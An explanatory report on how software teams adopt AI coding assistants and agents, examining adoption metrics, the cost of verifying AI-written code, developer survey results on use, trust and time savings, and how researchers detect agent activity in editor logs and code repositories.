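# AI coding assistants in practice: how teams use them, what checking their code costs, and why governance tools go unused

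## What counts as adoption and what checking costs

An AI coding assistant is any tool that helps write or change software using a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and code. Some assistants finish the line a developer is typing. Others answer questions in a chat window, and the newest kind takes a written request and carries out the whole task. Companies buy them mainly in the hope of writing software faster.

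Two problems make it hard to tell whether teams get what they paid for from AI coding assistants. First, people use "adoption" to mean anything from buying a licence to rebuilding a team's routine around the tool. Second, the time spent checking is hard to add up, because several people read, test and correct the assistant's code, and their time rarely appears in any one record.

### From line completion to agents

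Completion tools came first. When a developer types the start of a function in an editor, the tool suggests the rest, and the developer can accept it with a keystroke. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) dates Deep TabNine, an early example, to July 2019, and GitHub Copilot, which made the idea popular, to June 2021.

Chat assistants spread after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The developer describes a problem in ordinary language and gets back an explanation or a block of code. *Echoes of AI* (2025) points out that people use chat to produce larger pieces of code than they get from completion, including whole functions. With the early chat tools, the developer had to copy the answer into the project and run it.

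A coding agent edits and runs code itself. *The End of Code Review* (2026) defines it as a language model in a loop that can read and write files, execute commands, run tests and look up documentation, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. To fix a wrong calculation, an agent might search the project for the function, edit it, run the tests, read the error message and edit again. With code completion, the editor selects in advance which surrounding code the model receives. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) therefore treats access to tools as the key difference between agents and completion.

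Product names are a poor guide to which of these a developer is using. The code-hosting company GitHub sells completion, chat and several agents under the Copilot brand, though it lists the first two as "assistive" features and the agents as "agentic" ones. Researchers' terms vary too. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) calls completion and chat "copilots", while other researchers use "assistant" only for those two. Since most products now combine all of these, it is more practical to call every such tool a "coding assistant" and to use "coding agent" for those that work through many steps on their own.

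How developers check code depends on the kind of tool they use. With completion, they read a line or two at a time, while the purpose of the code is fresh in mind. An agent gives them a finished change, perhaps across several files, and they have to work out what it does. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes this as a shift in the developer's role from driver to reviewer.

### The path of a code change

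Suppose an online shop accepts expired discount codes, and a manager asks a developer to fix it. The shop's code is in a repository, which holds every file and its change history. The developer creates a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged, and saves edits there in batches called commits. The developer may type the fix by hand, accept completions or hand the request to an agent.

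The next step is a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before it becomes part of the project. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, each one has a page showing its description, commits, discussion, automated check results and "diff", a comparison of the old and new code on which reviewers comment line by line.

The automated checks usually include tests, which are small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test for the shop might submit an expired discount code and check that the shop rejects it. Tests catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for. If the fix reads the time from a server in another time zone, customers may lose the last few hours of a valid discount even though every test passes.

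A colleague reading the diff might notice a problem. *Software Engineering at Google* describes how the company reviews code. Reviewers comment on a change, and the author replies and uploads a new version, until a reviewer marks it "looks good to me". Each cycle is a review round, and a change can go through several rounds over several days. Google also requires approval from an owner of that part of the code and from someone qualified in the style of the programming language, though one person often fills all the roles. Google reports that review catches bugs, but it puts more weight on whether other engineers will be able to understand the code later, since people read code far more often than they write it.

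Then someone merges the change into the main version. A team can make the earlier steps compulsory with branch protection rules. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* explains that these rules disable the merge button until a colleague has approved the change and the required checks have passed. Without such rules, someone may merge a pull request that nobody has read.

An agent can do nearly all the work before review, including opening the pull request. The developer who asked for the change should check it before submitting, and a colleague checks it again afterwards. The developer at least benefits from using the tool, but the colleague may just have more to read.

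### Five meanings of "adoption"

A statement that a company has adopted coding assistants could refer to any of these stages:

1. Available: people could use the tool, because it is free to download or the company permits it.
2. Licensed: the company has paid for it and assigned access to particular people.
3. Tried: somebody has used it at least once.
4. Regularly used: people return to it at a stated frequency, such as every week.
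5. Embedded practice: a team applies it routinely, with someone responsible for it and consequences when people skip it.

The order is not strict. A developer can use a free assistant every day in a company that has never bought a licence.

Copilot's own statistics show how easy it is to confuse the stages of adoption. GitHub keeps licence records separate from usage reports, so the number of seats doesn't measure use. The usage reports count people active on a given day, over seven days and over 28 days. If 28 developers each open the tool once in 28 days, all on different days, the 28-day count is 28 and the daily count is one. "Agent adoption" on the same dashboard means the share of active licensed users who tried an agent in the current calendar month, so a single attempt is enough to count.

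GitHub has tried to measure adoption better by sorting users into phases by the features they use, with a threshold of two active days in 28. But someone who asks Copilot questions every day without applying its edits can still be classified among the "passive users". A developer can apparently reach the "agent first" phase without asking Copilot for anything, if it automatically reviews their pull requests on two days.

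None of these figures show embedded practice. Google's code review is a clear example of such practice. The company requires review for almost every change, however small, and an author cannot commit the change without approval. The equivalent for a coding assistant would be an agreed way of working that covers which tasks go to an agent, how people check the results and who is responsible for them. Swanson, in *How Is an IT Innovation Assimilated*, places the end of the process where people take a technology for granted and no longer see it as separate from their work. Reaching that point takes more than buying the technology. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) cites the sociologist Everett Rogers's five stages of adoption (knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation) for the claim that most failures happen in the last two, after the organisation has decided to adopt.

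The same ladder applies to governance tools, meaning software, templates or frameworks designed to make sure AI is built or used according to stated rules. Examples include an instruction file that tells coding agents how to work in a repository, and Copilot's administrator settings, which let a company set policies, keep an audit log and block the assistant from accessing certain files. An audit log that nobody reads counts only as available. Many governance tools are free, so there are often no sales figures to suggest that an organisation even intended to use them.

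### The assimilation gap

In *The illusory diffusion of innovation*, the information systems researchers Fichman and Kemerer (1999) introduced the term "assimilation gap" for the difference between how many organisations have acquired a technology and how many have deployed it.

In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 90 buy a coding assistant and 35 come to use it routinely. Analysts could report adoption as 90% based on sales data or 35% based on routine use without making an arithmetical mistake.

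Fichman and Kemerer compared the curves for purchases and routine use over time, which is more informative than a single count. Suppose 20, 60 and then 90 of the 100 firms have bought the tool by the end of each of three years, while 10, 25 and then 35 routinely use it. The gap grows from 10 to 35 to 55. Part of it is ordinary delay, because a firm that bought the tool last month has hardly had time to use it. If routine use later climbs towards 90, the gap was mostly a lag. If it stays near 35, most of the buyers have paid for something they do not routinely use. A survey taken in year three would not show which of these was the case.

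All three of the older software technologies in their data had significant gaps, and the gap was very pronounced for computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which automated parts of designing and building programs. Fichman and Kemerer identify two features that may predispose a technology to this pattern. One is increasing returns to adoption, where a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. The other is a knowledge barrier, where a firm has to learn a good deal before the technology it bought is useful. They conclude that observers should be cautious about inferring from sales that a technology will be widely used.

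As Swanson notes, their definition allows a gap between any two stages, so one could equally measure the distance from trying a tool to embedding it. The unit also matters, because counting firms gives a company with one keen team the same weight as a company where everybody uses the tool. One study that Swanson reviews avoided this by measuring the proportion of a firm's development projects that used the technology.

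### What checking costs

The verification burden is the time and attention that people spend reading, testing, correcting and approving AI-written code. A simple formula shows how it cuts into the time saved on one change:

time saved = M − (D + V + pR)

M is the time the change would take by hand. D is the time spent directing the tool, including any waiting the developer cannot use for something else. V is the time spent checking the result, p is the chance that it needs repair, and R is how long a repair takes.

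Suppose, using invented numbers, that the change would take 60 minutes by hand. With the tool, the developer spends 10 minutes directing it and 20 checking its code. There is a 30% chance that the code needs a 50-minute repair, which adds 15 minutes on average. The total is 45 minutes, so the developer saves 15. If a colleague then needs 15 minutes longer to review the change than a handwritten version, the team saves nothing. Only the extra review time counts, because the colleague would have reviewed handwritten code too.

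Even if the tool never made a mistake (p = 0), the developer would still spend 30 minutes directing it and checking its work, so the task would go at most twice as fast until checking took less time. Once p reaches 60%, the developer saves no time.

*GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), uses a similar calculation: the model's working time, plus an expert's review time, plus the chance of an unsatisfactory result multiplied by the time to do the whole task by hand. This assumes that every failure means redoing the whole task. In software, a repair may take two minutes, or longer than M if the developer has to untangle the change before starting again. Patwardhan and colleagues also acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes.

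That omission is serious, because the quickest way to improve the result of such a formula is to stop checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) separates two things that p combines: the chance that the draft contains a fault, and the chance that the checker finds it. Suppose 40% of drafts are faulty and 20 minutes of checking finds three in four of the faults. Then p is 30%, and 10% of changes go out with a fault. A developer who skips the check finds and repairs nothing, and so appears to save 50 minutes per change instead of 15, but 40% of changes now go out faulty. Those extra 35 minutes per change come with 30 more faults per hundred changes. Skipping the check therefore saves time overall only if each extra fault takes less than about two hours to deal with later, and that work usually falls to someone else.

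Lijo's model also gives a rule for when to stop checking. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find a fault that is present, and c the loss, in minutes, from a fault that escapes. If steady checking finds a fault at a constant rate, another minute is worth spending until the chance that a fault remains falls to κ/(c − R). With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, that is about 0.85%. The tool's error rate is not in the formula, so a sensible checker who knows that rate will let through the same share of faults with a mediocre tool as with a better one. The better tool only shortens the checking, until it is reliable enough to need none. Code that is easier to check lowers κ, so fewer faults escape. This all assumes that the checker judges the tool correctly. A checker who trusts it too much will stop sooner and let more faults through.

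### What each kind of evidence can measure

No single source provides all of these quantities for the formula. M is especially hard to measure, because a developer who has made a change with an assistant cannot then make it for the first time by hand.

| Method | What it can measure | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | What developers believe, prefer and report doing, including the time they think they save | Time actually spent; people who did not answer |
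| Usage logs (telemetry) | Who used which feature, when and how often | Reasons for use; tools outside the log; whether anyone understood the code |
| Experiments | The average effect on time or quality when researchers assign the tool by chance | Work unlike the study's tasks; costs that arise after the study ends |
| Observation | How people direct, read, test and repair AI-written code | How common the behaviour is, since samples are small |
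| Repository data | Pull requests, review rounds, time to merge and written rules | AI use that leaves no mark; checking before submission |

*Evolving with AI* (2026) distinguishes telemetry, which captures what developers do, from surveys, which capture what they recognise. Logs can miss some of what developers do, though. Copilot's count of accepted code, for example, includes copies made with its Copy button but not those made with a keyboard shortcut. *RECAP* (2026) argues that chat logs or commits alone are not enough to understand how developers work with AI, and offers software that links each prompt to the edits that followed and replays the session.

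Experiments come closest to measuring M, because one group works without the tool. But Lijo shows that when each task is done only once, experiments identify the average saving, not the saving on any particular task. Logs and repositories are subject to selection effects, because the developers who choose to use an assistant, and the tasks they give it, may differ from the rest in ways that also affect speed. A team that merges more pull requests after it starts using an agent may already have been speeding up.

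## Surveys of developers: use, trust and reported time savings

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site about coding, runs one of the largest regular surveys of programmers. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received responses from 30,903 people in 169 countries. Only 14,428 of them gave their attitude to AI tools and 14,304 said how far they trust the output, so the percentages on those two subjects describe fewer than half of the respondents.

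### How many use AI, and for what

Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The 79% consists of 47% who used them daily, 18% weekly and 14% monthly or less often. Another 5% planned to start soon, which brings the share who use or plan to use AI to the 84% reported in Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools*. The adoption rate for 2025 could therefore be given as 47%, 79% or 84%, depending on who is counted.

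Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports daily use by 73% of people who already use coding assistants or agents. This figure is not directly comparable with the 47% for 2025, which is a share of everyone who answered the question. Dividing 2025's daily users by all users that year gives 60%, a fairer starting point but still not an exact match.

The 2026 figures for hours of use per day have a similar problem, because they may cover only daily users rather than all respondents. In the breakdown, 31% use AI for four hours or more, 24% for two to four hours and 26% for one to two. These add up to 81%, which is probably the basis for Stack Overflow's statement that 80% of respondents use AI for at least an hour a day. But the company's blog post describes the top group as a third of daily users. If the whole breakdown covers only daily users, the share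 of all respondents who use AI for at least an hour a day must be lower. It is also unclear what counts as an hour of use when an agent works in the background while the developer does something else.

Among people who use AI, 66% use coding agents and 63% use chatbots. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is the most popular agent at 66%, ahead of GitHub Copilot at 59%. Agent use has grown quickly, from 31% of respondents in the 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026. Many of the 2025 users used agents only occasionally. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* puts daily agent use that year at 14% and reports that 38% of developers had no plans to use agents. Kapani (2026), in *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?*, reports a similar gap for Claude Code, with 78% adoption and 50% daily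 use.

Developers mostly use AI where they can judge the result. In 2026, 67% used it to generate code in areas they already knew and 61% to find and fix bugs, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live software that customers depend on. In the online shop from the earlier example, tests and a reviewer can catch a mistake in the assistant's check for expired discount codes before it reaches customers, but a mistake the assistant makes while restarting the payment service affects them immediately.

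Caution probably explains only part of the 20%, though, because many developers never run production systems, with or without AI. Finding out how often people keep AI away from this work would require figures for only the developers who do it.

### Who answers

Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026), so frequent visitors are more likely to see it. Respondents also choose whether to take part. The sample size of 30,000 makes the percentages more precise, but it doesn't make the respondents more typical of developers.

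The direction of the resulting error is hard to guess. Among the 2026 respondents, 64% visit Stack Overflow less often for simple questions than they used to. Developers who have stopped visiting because they ask an AI instead may never see the survey invitation, which would make AI use look too low. But people with little interest in AI may skip the AI questions, which would make AI use look too high. The survey has also shrunk, from more than 49,000 respondents in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI*, 2025) to 30,903 in 2026.

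In 2026, 8,949 people had a favourable attitude to AI tools, which is 62% of those who answered the question but 29% of all respondents. The true share among all respondents could be anywhere from 29% to 82%, depending on the views of those who didn't answer. There is no particular reason to believe that they all dislike AI, but 62% is a good estimate for all respondents only if their views are similar to those of the people who answered.

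Changes to the survey also make years harder to compare. Until 2025, Stack Overflow asked whether people used AI tools in their "development process". In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work" and had people select the kinds they use. It also stopped asking whether they were developers by profession, so Our World in Data now counts those who create code as a primary part of their job. Even before 2026, the number of people behind each year's figure ranged from 26,004 to 67,237 in Our World in Data's earlier version of the series. The growth since 2023 is too large for these changes to explain fully, but a difference of a few percentage points between 2025 and 2026 would mean very little.

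### The jump in trust

Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output in 2026, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures come from different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether trust rose.

In 2025, developers rated their trust in the accuracy of AI tools on a scale that ran from high trust to distrust, with a neutral option between them. In 2026, they chose a statement about the circumstances in which they trust AI output:

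| Answer in 2026 | Share | Part of the 87%? |
|---|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% | Yes |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% | Yes |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% | Yes |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% | Yes |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% | No |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% | No |

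Stack Overflow changed the answer options for its trust question between 2025 and 2026, so a developer could be newly counted as trusting AI without having changed their mind. A developer who reads every line an assistant writes and has no firm opinion of its accuracy would probably have picked the neutral option in 2025. The 2026 survey had no neutral option, and the closest answer was "when I can easily verify the output", which Stack Overflow counts as trust. A developer who thinks AI code is usually wrong and uses it only for throwaway scripts could have picked "distrust" in 2025 and "low-risk work tasks only" in 2026, which also counts as trust.

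The same table can also give the opposite result. If trust means relying on AI for many tasks, only the second and fourth answers count, and trust would have fallen from 31% to 23%. This comparison is no better than Stack Overflow's, but it shows how much the result depends on which answers are counted. To measure a change, Stack Overflow would have had to repeat the old question or ask the same people both versions.

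48% of respondents said they would trust AI if its work was easy to check, and a different 16% said they would if the task was low-risk. Stack Overflow's summary merges these answers, saying that people trust AI only for low-risk, easily verifiable tasks. Someone who trusts code only after verifying it is hardly trusting the tool. The 48%'s answer is closer to a willingness to use AI when V, the time spent checking, is small.

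Sources also differ on the 2025 figure. In February 2026, a Stack Overflow blog post on the "trust gap" put it at 29%, down 11 points from 2024. In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said it was about 30%, down from about 40%. Tech.co's news report *Survey* gave 33%, down from 43%, and the 2026 results give 31%.

These figures probably come from the same answers, counted in different ways. The 29% and the 33% are reported with almost the same fall since 2024, and the lower series is three or four points below the higher one in both years. This pattern could arise if the lower series left out a small group, such as those with high rather than moderate trust, or covered a slightly different set of respondents. The 31% may come from a third way of counting. According to Computing, 31% was also the share who *distrusted* AI tools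 in 2024. About three in ten developers trusted the accuracy of AI tools in 2025, which is precise enough for most purposes.

The fall in trust between 2024 and 2025 looks better supported than the supposed rise that followed. Distrust rose from 31% to 46%, even though the survey added a neutral option in 2025 that should have drawn people away from distrust as well as trust. Stack Overflow notes that the new option redistributed the answers, which could account for some of the drop in trust.

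### Speed and value

Developers' estimates of how much time AI saves them are harder to make than judgments about whether they like or trust it, because they have to estimate M, the time the work would have taken by hand, without having done it that way.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more value they produced, respondents gave median answers of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

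The difference arises because people take on different work when AI makes it faster. METR gives the example of someone who spends 10% of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. In a 40-hour week, that is four hours on the website and 36 on everything else. If AI makes no difference to the rest, the same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without it, so the speed-up is 3.9 times. But this person would never have built the website without AI, and it may be of little use, so the value of the week's work could have barely changed.

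The question "how much faster are you with AI?" has at least two correct answers, the speedup on tasks people would have done anyway and the speedup on the tasks they do now that they have AI. METR suspects that respondents to such surveys often give the second, which is higher. A manager who wants to know whether the existing backlog will shrink needs the first.

METR asked respondents about value in three ways: how many months they would need without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI the team would have to hire, and what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers two months to the first question should answer about half to the third. The answers to these two questions were noticeably inconsistent, which suggests that many respondents had no stable number in mind.

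METR has further reasons for doubting the size of the answers:

- Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about METR's earlier experiment, in which developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR leans towards thinking that this made their answers more realistic, though it might have made them too pessimistic, or their work might differ.
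- METR looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. For two of them it could see public work, and it is confident that both overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, although METR thought this showed quantity more than value, and for the remaining two there was too little information.
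- Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Others came through GitHub, social media and the professional networks of METR's staff. About 70% received payment, averaging $200. Half regularly used Claude Code.

The typical respondent also put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and, as a forecast, 2.5 times for March 2027. The first figure was recalled a year later and the last is a guess, so they show that respondents believe AI is helping them more and expect this to continue. METR notes that 1.3 is close to what developers in its early experiment felt at the time, which is some evidence that people remember their impressions consistently, but not that those impressions were right.

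As another check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent would sacrifice 29% of salary to keep access for a month. This is consistent with the belief that the tools are very valuable, but METR considers it weak evidence. METR had an AI model estimate salaries from employer and location, and some of the amounts exceeded the respondent's estimated wage. Most of the extra value from employees' productivity also goes to their employer.

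### The fall in hours saved

In surveys by Atlassian, which sells software for managing development work, 68% of developers said in 2025 that AI saved them at least ten hours a week, but only 26% said so in 2026, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). A Swiss news report, Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), gives the 2026 figure as 25%.

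*The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (Atlassian, 2025) reports a survey of 1,750 developers and 1,750 managers in six countries, which Wakefield Research conducted for Atlassian in March 2025. Of the developers, 1% said that generative AI saved them less than 4 hours a week, 31% said 4 to 10 hours, 46% said 11 to 20, 19% said 21 to 30 and 3% said more than 30. In total, 68% reported saving at least 11 hours a week. The question covered the whole working week, including searching for information and writing documentation.

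The 2026 sample was different, with just over 1,100 practitioners and about 400 leaders. In samples of this size, chance would shift a percentage by only a few points, so it cannot explain a fall of 42 points. A different mix of people or a change in the question could each explain part of it. Inside IT does not give the question's wording or answer options for 2026. Unless both match those of 2025, the two percentages do not measure a change in the time AI saves.

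Atlassian has compared answers to different questions before. In 2024 it asked developers how helpful AI tools were for productivity. Of those who answered, 30% said "not at all", 32% found them slightly helpful, and 38% said "moderately", "very" or "extremely" (5% chose "extremely"). A year later it asked how many hours the tools saved, and described the result as a "sizeable jump" from 2024. It also wrote that only 38% of developers had reported any time saving in 2024, which leaves out the 32% who had found the tools slightly helpful.

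The 68% figure was already hard to believe. It would mean that most developers got back more than a quarter of a 40-hour week, and 22% of them more than half. Atlassian's own report cites research that developers spend 16% of their time writing code, or about six and a half hours a week. Most of the savings would have to come from other work, yet the same developers and managers said their biggest waste of time was finding information, which is one of the main things people use AI for. The lowest option was "less than 4 hours", and people who saved nothing had no separate answer. Some of the fall may be a return to more realistic answers.

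The other results from 2026 are consistent with the idea that checking code uses up part of the time AI saves. Inside IT reports that 87% of practitioners say AI helps them write and ship code faster, while 65% report extra work reviewing AI-generated code. These figures are compatible with only a quarter saving ten hours. InfoQ reports that engineering leaders say they spend more time managing and correcting AI output than developers do.

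Inside IT reports that 72% agree there is more friction in software development than before AI, but this figure calls for more caution. InfoQ reports that only 28% see noticeably less friction. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the 72% may well include everyone who noticed no difference.

Developers may also have a reason to sound positive. Inside IT reports that 60% of employees say their company treats AI use as an indicator of productivity, although only 42% of leaders believe they are measuring the right thing to show AI's benefits. When a company counts AI use as good performance, its developers have some stake in how they answer questions about use and benefits, even in an anonymous survey.

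### The same engineers six months later

Annual surveys draw different people each time, so they cannot show whether any individual's experience has changed. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, asked professional software engineers the same questions in October 2024 and April 2025. Of the 158 eligible participants in the first round, 95 also completed the second.

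In both rounds, 84% said that their productivity had improved since they started using an assistant. Of the matched participants, 77% gave the same rating both times, and none moved to a negative one. Vella and Blincoe deliberately left "productivity" undefined, so one person may have been thinking of lines of code and another of finished projects.

Participants' other ratings changed more. Vella and Blincoe asked how the assistant affected how quickly people get feedback, how much mental effort the work takes, and whether they can concentrate without interruption. The share who said at least one of these had become worse rose from 14% to 27%, or from roughly 13 people to 25. Loss of concentration was the most common complaint. One participant wrote that the assistant "does break the flow, but still speeds up the overall process". On average, participants still rated the effect on all three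 as positive, and their rating for feedback improved further.

The engineers also rated whether they spent more or less time on six tasks. By the second round, 82% reported spending less time writing code. Reviewing was the only task that took more time on average, and only slightly, at 3.15 on a scale where 3 means no change. Vella and Blincoe compared the average for designing, writing and restructuring code with that for reviewing, testing and debugging. The balance moved towards the second group by a statistically significant amount, although neither average changed significantly on its own.

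This is modest evidence that checking takes up more of the work. Vella and Blincoe suggest that the scale may miss some checking, because engineers who decide whether to accept a suggestion may not think of that as "reviewing" or "testing". They propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an assistant, evaluating its output and correcting it. People can't report time spent on this work separately in a survey that lists only the traditional tasks.

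The sample probably leans towards people who like the tools. Participants had to be using an assistant, so an engineer who gave up on AI between the rounds would have dropped out of the matched group. Vella and Blincoe found no significant differences in gender, experience, role, programming language, company size or country between those who stayed and those who left, but they did not compare their opinions of AI, which would matter most here. They recruited mainly through professional networks, and 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand. The second round took place in April 2025, before much of the recent growth in agents.

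### Inside one company

Surveys across many companies mix people with different tools, rules and kinds of work. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 people at a single technology company in May 2025. Only a quarter worked in the software division, while 30% worked in finance and operations and 25% in research.

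Reasons for using assistants varied by department. In research, nearly everyone wanted to be more productive, while people in global sales cared just as much about improving code quality. Consultants often wanted help understanding existing code. Everyone valued correctness most, but sales staff ranked security first among the benefits they got from the tools, and researchers wanted assistants they could adapt to specialised code.

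Overall, 88% perceived a gain in productivity, and 44 people put it at 25% or more. Those 44 are 77% of the 57 respondents. Vukovic and colleagues also describe them as 97.8% of the users who answered that question, which means about a dozen people left it blank. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only the higher one would think the company was nearly unanimous.

Many respondents kept only 25% to 50% of the code the assistant generated. This is consistent with the gains they reported, because a rejected suggestion may take only a second to dismiss and may still point towards a solution. But developers have to read code before rejecting it, and a question about the share of code kept does not measure that time.

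Vukovic and colleagues also reviewed 35 earlier surveys, each with 10 to 17,420 participants. Productivity was the benefit people mentioned most. Most of the surveys concerned ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot and looked at short-term effects, and only four covered quality assurance. None compared groups from different divisions of the same company, and they included little analysis of how people work with agents.

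## Usage logs and code repositories: what developers do with the tools

Survey answers depend on memory and on how people understand the question. Code editor telemetry and public repository histories avoid both problems because they record actions as they happen. But researchers still have to decide who counts as a user and what counts as AI-written code, and their results depend heavily on those decisions.

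### Two years of editor logs

*Evolving with AI* uses logs from JetBrains, which makes code editors and sells an AI assistant that runs inside them. Four of the six researchers work for JetBrains, which has a commercial interest in the results. The researchers analysed almost 152 million actions recorded on 800 devices between October 2022 and October 2024, treating each device as one developer. They also surveyed 62 developers who had used AI for coding and interviewed five of them.

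The 400 "AI users" used JetBrains AI Assistant at least once every month from April to October 2024. The 400 "non-users" never used it in the two years. Developers who used it less regularly, such as those who tried it and gave up, are in neither group.

A non-user here is anyone who didn't use JetBrains' own assistant, so a developer who asked ChatGPT for code every day could count as one. Such cases may be common, since 42 of the 62 AI users in the survey used ChatGPT and 29 used GitHub Copilot, but only 23 used JetBrains AI Assistant.

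For each device, the researchers counted five kinds of action per month and estimated how fast the counts were rising or falling:

| Dimension | What the logs count | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, non-users | What survey respondents reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82% more productive |
| Code quality | Debugging sessions started | No significant trend | −0.46 | 48% better quality, 10% worse |
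| Editing | Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 | 44% edit more, 50% no change |
| Reuse | Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37% reuse more, 19% less |
| Context switching | Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 26% switch more, 21% less, 53% no change |

By the end of the two years, AI users typed about 13,500 more characters a month than at the start, and non-users about 1,700 more. AI users also returned to the editor from another window about seven more times per working day, while non-users did so about eight fewer times.

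Developers' impressions match the logs most closely on productivity, if typing more is taken as a measure of it. About half of the respondents noticed no change in how much they edited or switched context, but the logs show AI users doing more of both. *Evolving with AI* suggests that developers may still leave the editor to check or compare the assistant's answers, although having an assistant there should in principle save trips to the browser. If so, some of the extra switching is part of the work of checking the assistant's output.

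The survey respondents were not the people in the logs, so the study doesn't show that anyone misjudged their own behaviour. The measures are also rough, since someone who lets an assistant write half their code might type less and still finish more. Developers may start a debugging session because the code is faulty or because they are being careful; one interviewee said of AI-written code, "I triple-check it".

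How the researchers chose the two groups could explain part of the difference in trends. AI users had to be active in every month from April to October 2024, while non-users only had to be active in October 2022 and October 2024. A non-user who spent the summer of 2024 on other work would have zeros for those months, which would pull the group's trend down. The trends also begin in October 2022, up to 18 months before the period in which users had to use the assistant, so some of the growth may have come before they adopted it. The researchers treat the differences as associations and note that AI users were generally more active in the editor.

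### Monthly, weekly and daily use

One use a month is a low threshold for counting someone as a user. If 20 developers on a team of 100 open an assistant every working day, 30 open one once a week, 30 once a month and 20 never, then 80% of the team is active in a given month, about 58% in a typical week and about 28% on a typical day.

Now suppose the 30 monthly users start opening the tool every week. Weekly use rises from 58% to 80% and daily use from 28% to 32%, but monthly use stays at 80%. Once most people have tried a tool, a monthly count can't show whether it is becoming a habit. The same is true of survey figures that count any use, such as Stack Overflow's.

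Studies of code repositories usually set an even lower threshold, counting a project as an adopter if it contains any trace of an agent, even a single commit from a year ago. Their adoption figures are therefore closer to a count of projects that have tried an agent than of projects that use one regularly.

### How researchers detect agents

Code completion leaves no mark in a project's history, since the developer saves the result like any other code. Coding agents often do leave marks, and researchers search for several kinds:

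| Trace | What it misses | What it can wrongly count |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account as author of a commit | Work that the agent saves under the developer's name | Very little |
| A trailer (a line at the end of a commit message), such as "Co-authored-by: Claude" | Commits made by hand, or with the signature switched off | Human-written commits that credit or mention the tool |
| A tag in the author's name, such as "(aider)" | Developers who leave the tag out | People who happen to be called Claude |
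| A configuration or instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md | Settings kept on the developer's computer or in another repository | Projects where somebody set up an agent and then stopped using it |
| The branch name or label of a pull request | Agents that commit directly | Commits the developer added by hand to the same pull request |

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, compared the first four methods across more than 180 million repositories. They found 850,157 commits by the agent Claude Code up to October 2025 by combining the methods they applied to it. A search for its account name alone found 28,154 of these, or 3.3%. For another agent, Aider, they found only four configuration files but 25,215 commits with its name tag.

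They also checked 495 matches by hand. Every match by account name was correct. Matches by commit message were correct 75% of the time in the older data and 90.5% in the newer data. For matches by name tag, the figures were 79% and 87%. Of the configuration files, 92% belonged to the agent in question, but having such a file doesn't prove that anyone uses the agent. Among 21,078 projects with Claude configuration files, 63.6% also had a commit signed by Claude. In the rest, developers may have abandoned Claude, never started using it, or used it without leaving a signature.

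Counting pull requests instead of commits can reverse a ranking of agents by popularity. Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by agents. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 commits in their own data, while Claude Code had only 5,137 pull requests but 850,157 commits. Codex mostly works through pull requests, and projects often "squash" these, combining all the commits into one and losing the agent's signature.

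Developers can also remove the traces deliberately. Claude Code has a setting that turns off its signature, and *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* reports instruction files that tell agents never to sign a commit. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found that some projects require a commit trailer disclosing AI use, while others forbid the trailer that agents add by default. Two projects that use agents equally could therefore look very different to a researcher.

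### How many GitHub projects use agents

Hora and colleagues put adoption of coding agents in early 2026 at "close to 30% overall" and 76% in new projects. Each figure is the upper end of a range from earlier work by an overlapping group of researchers.

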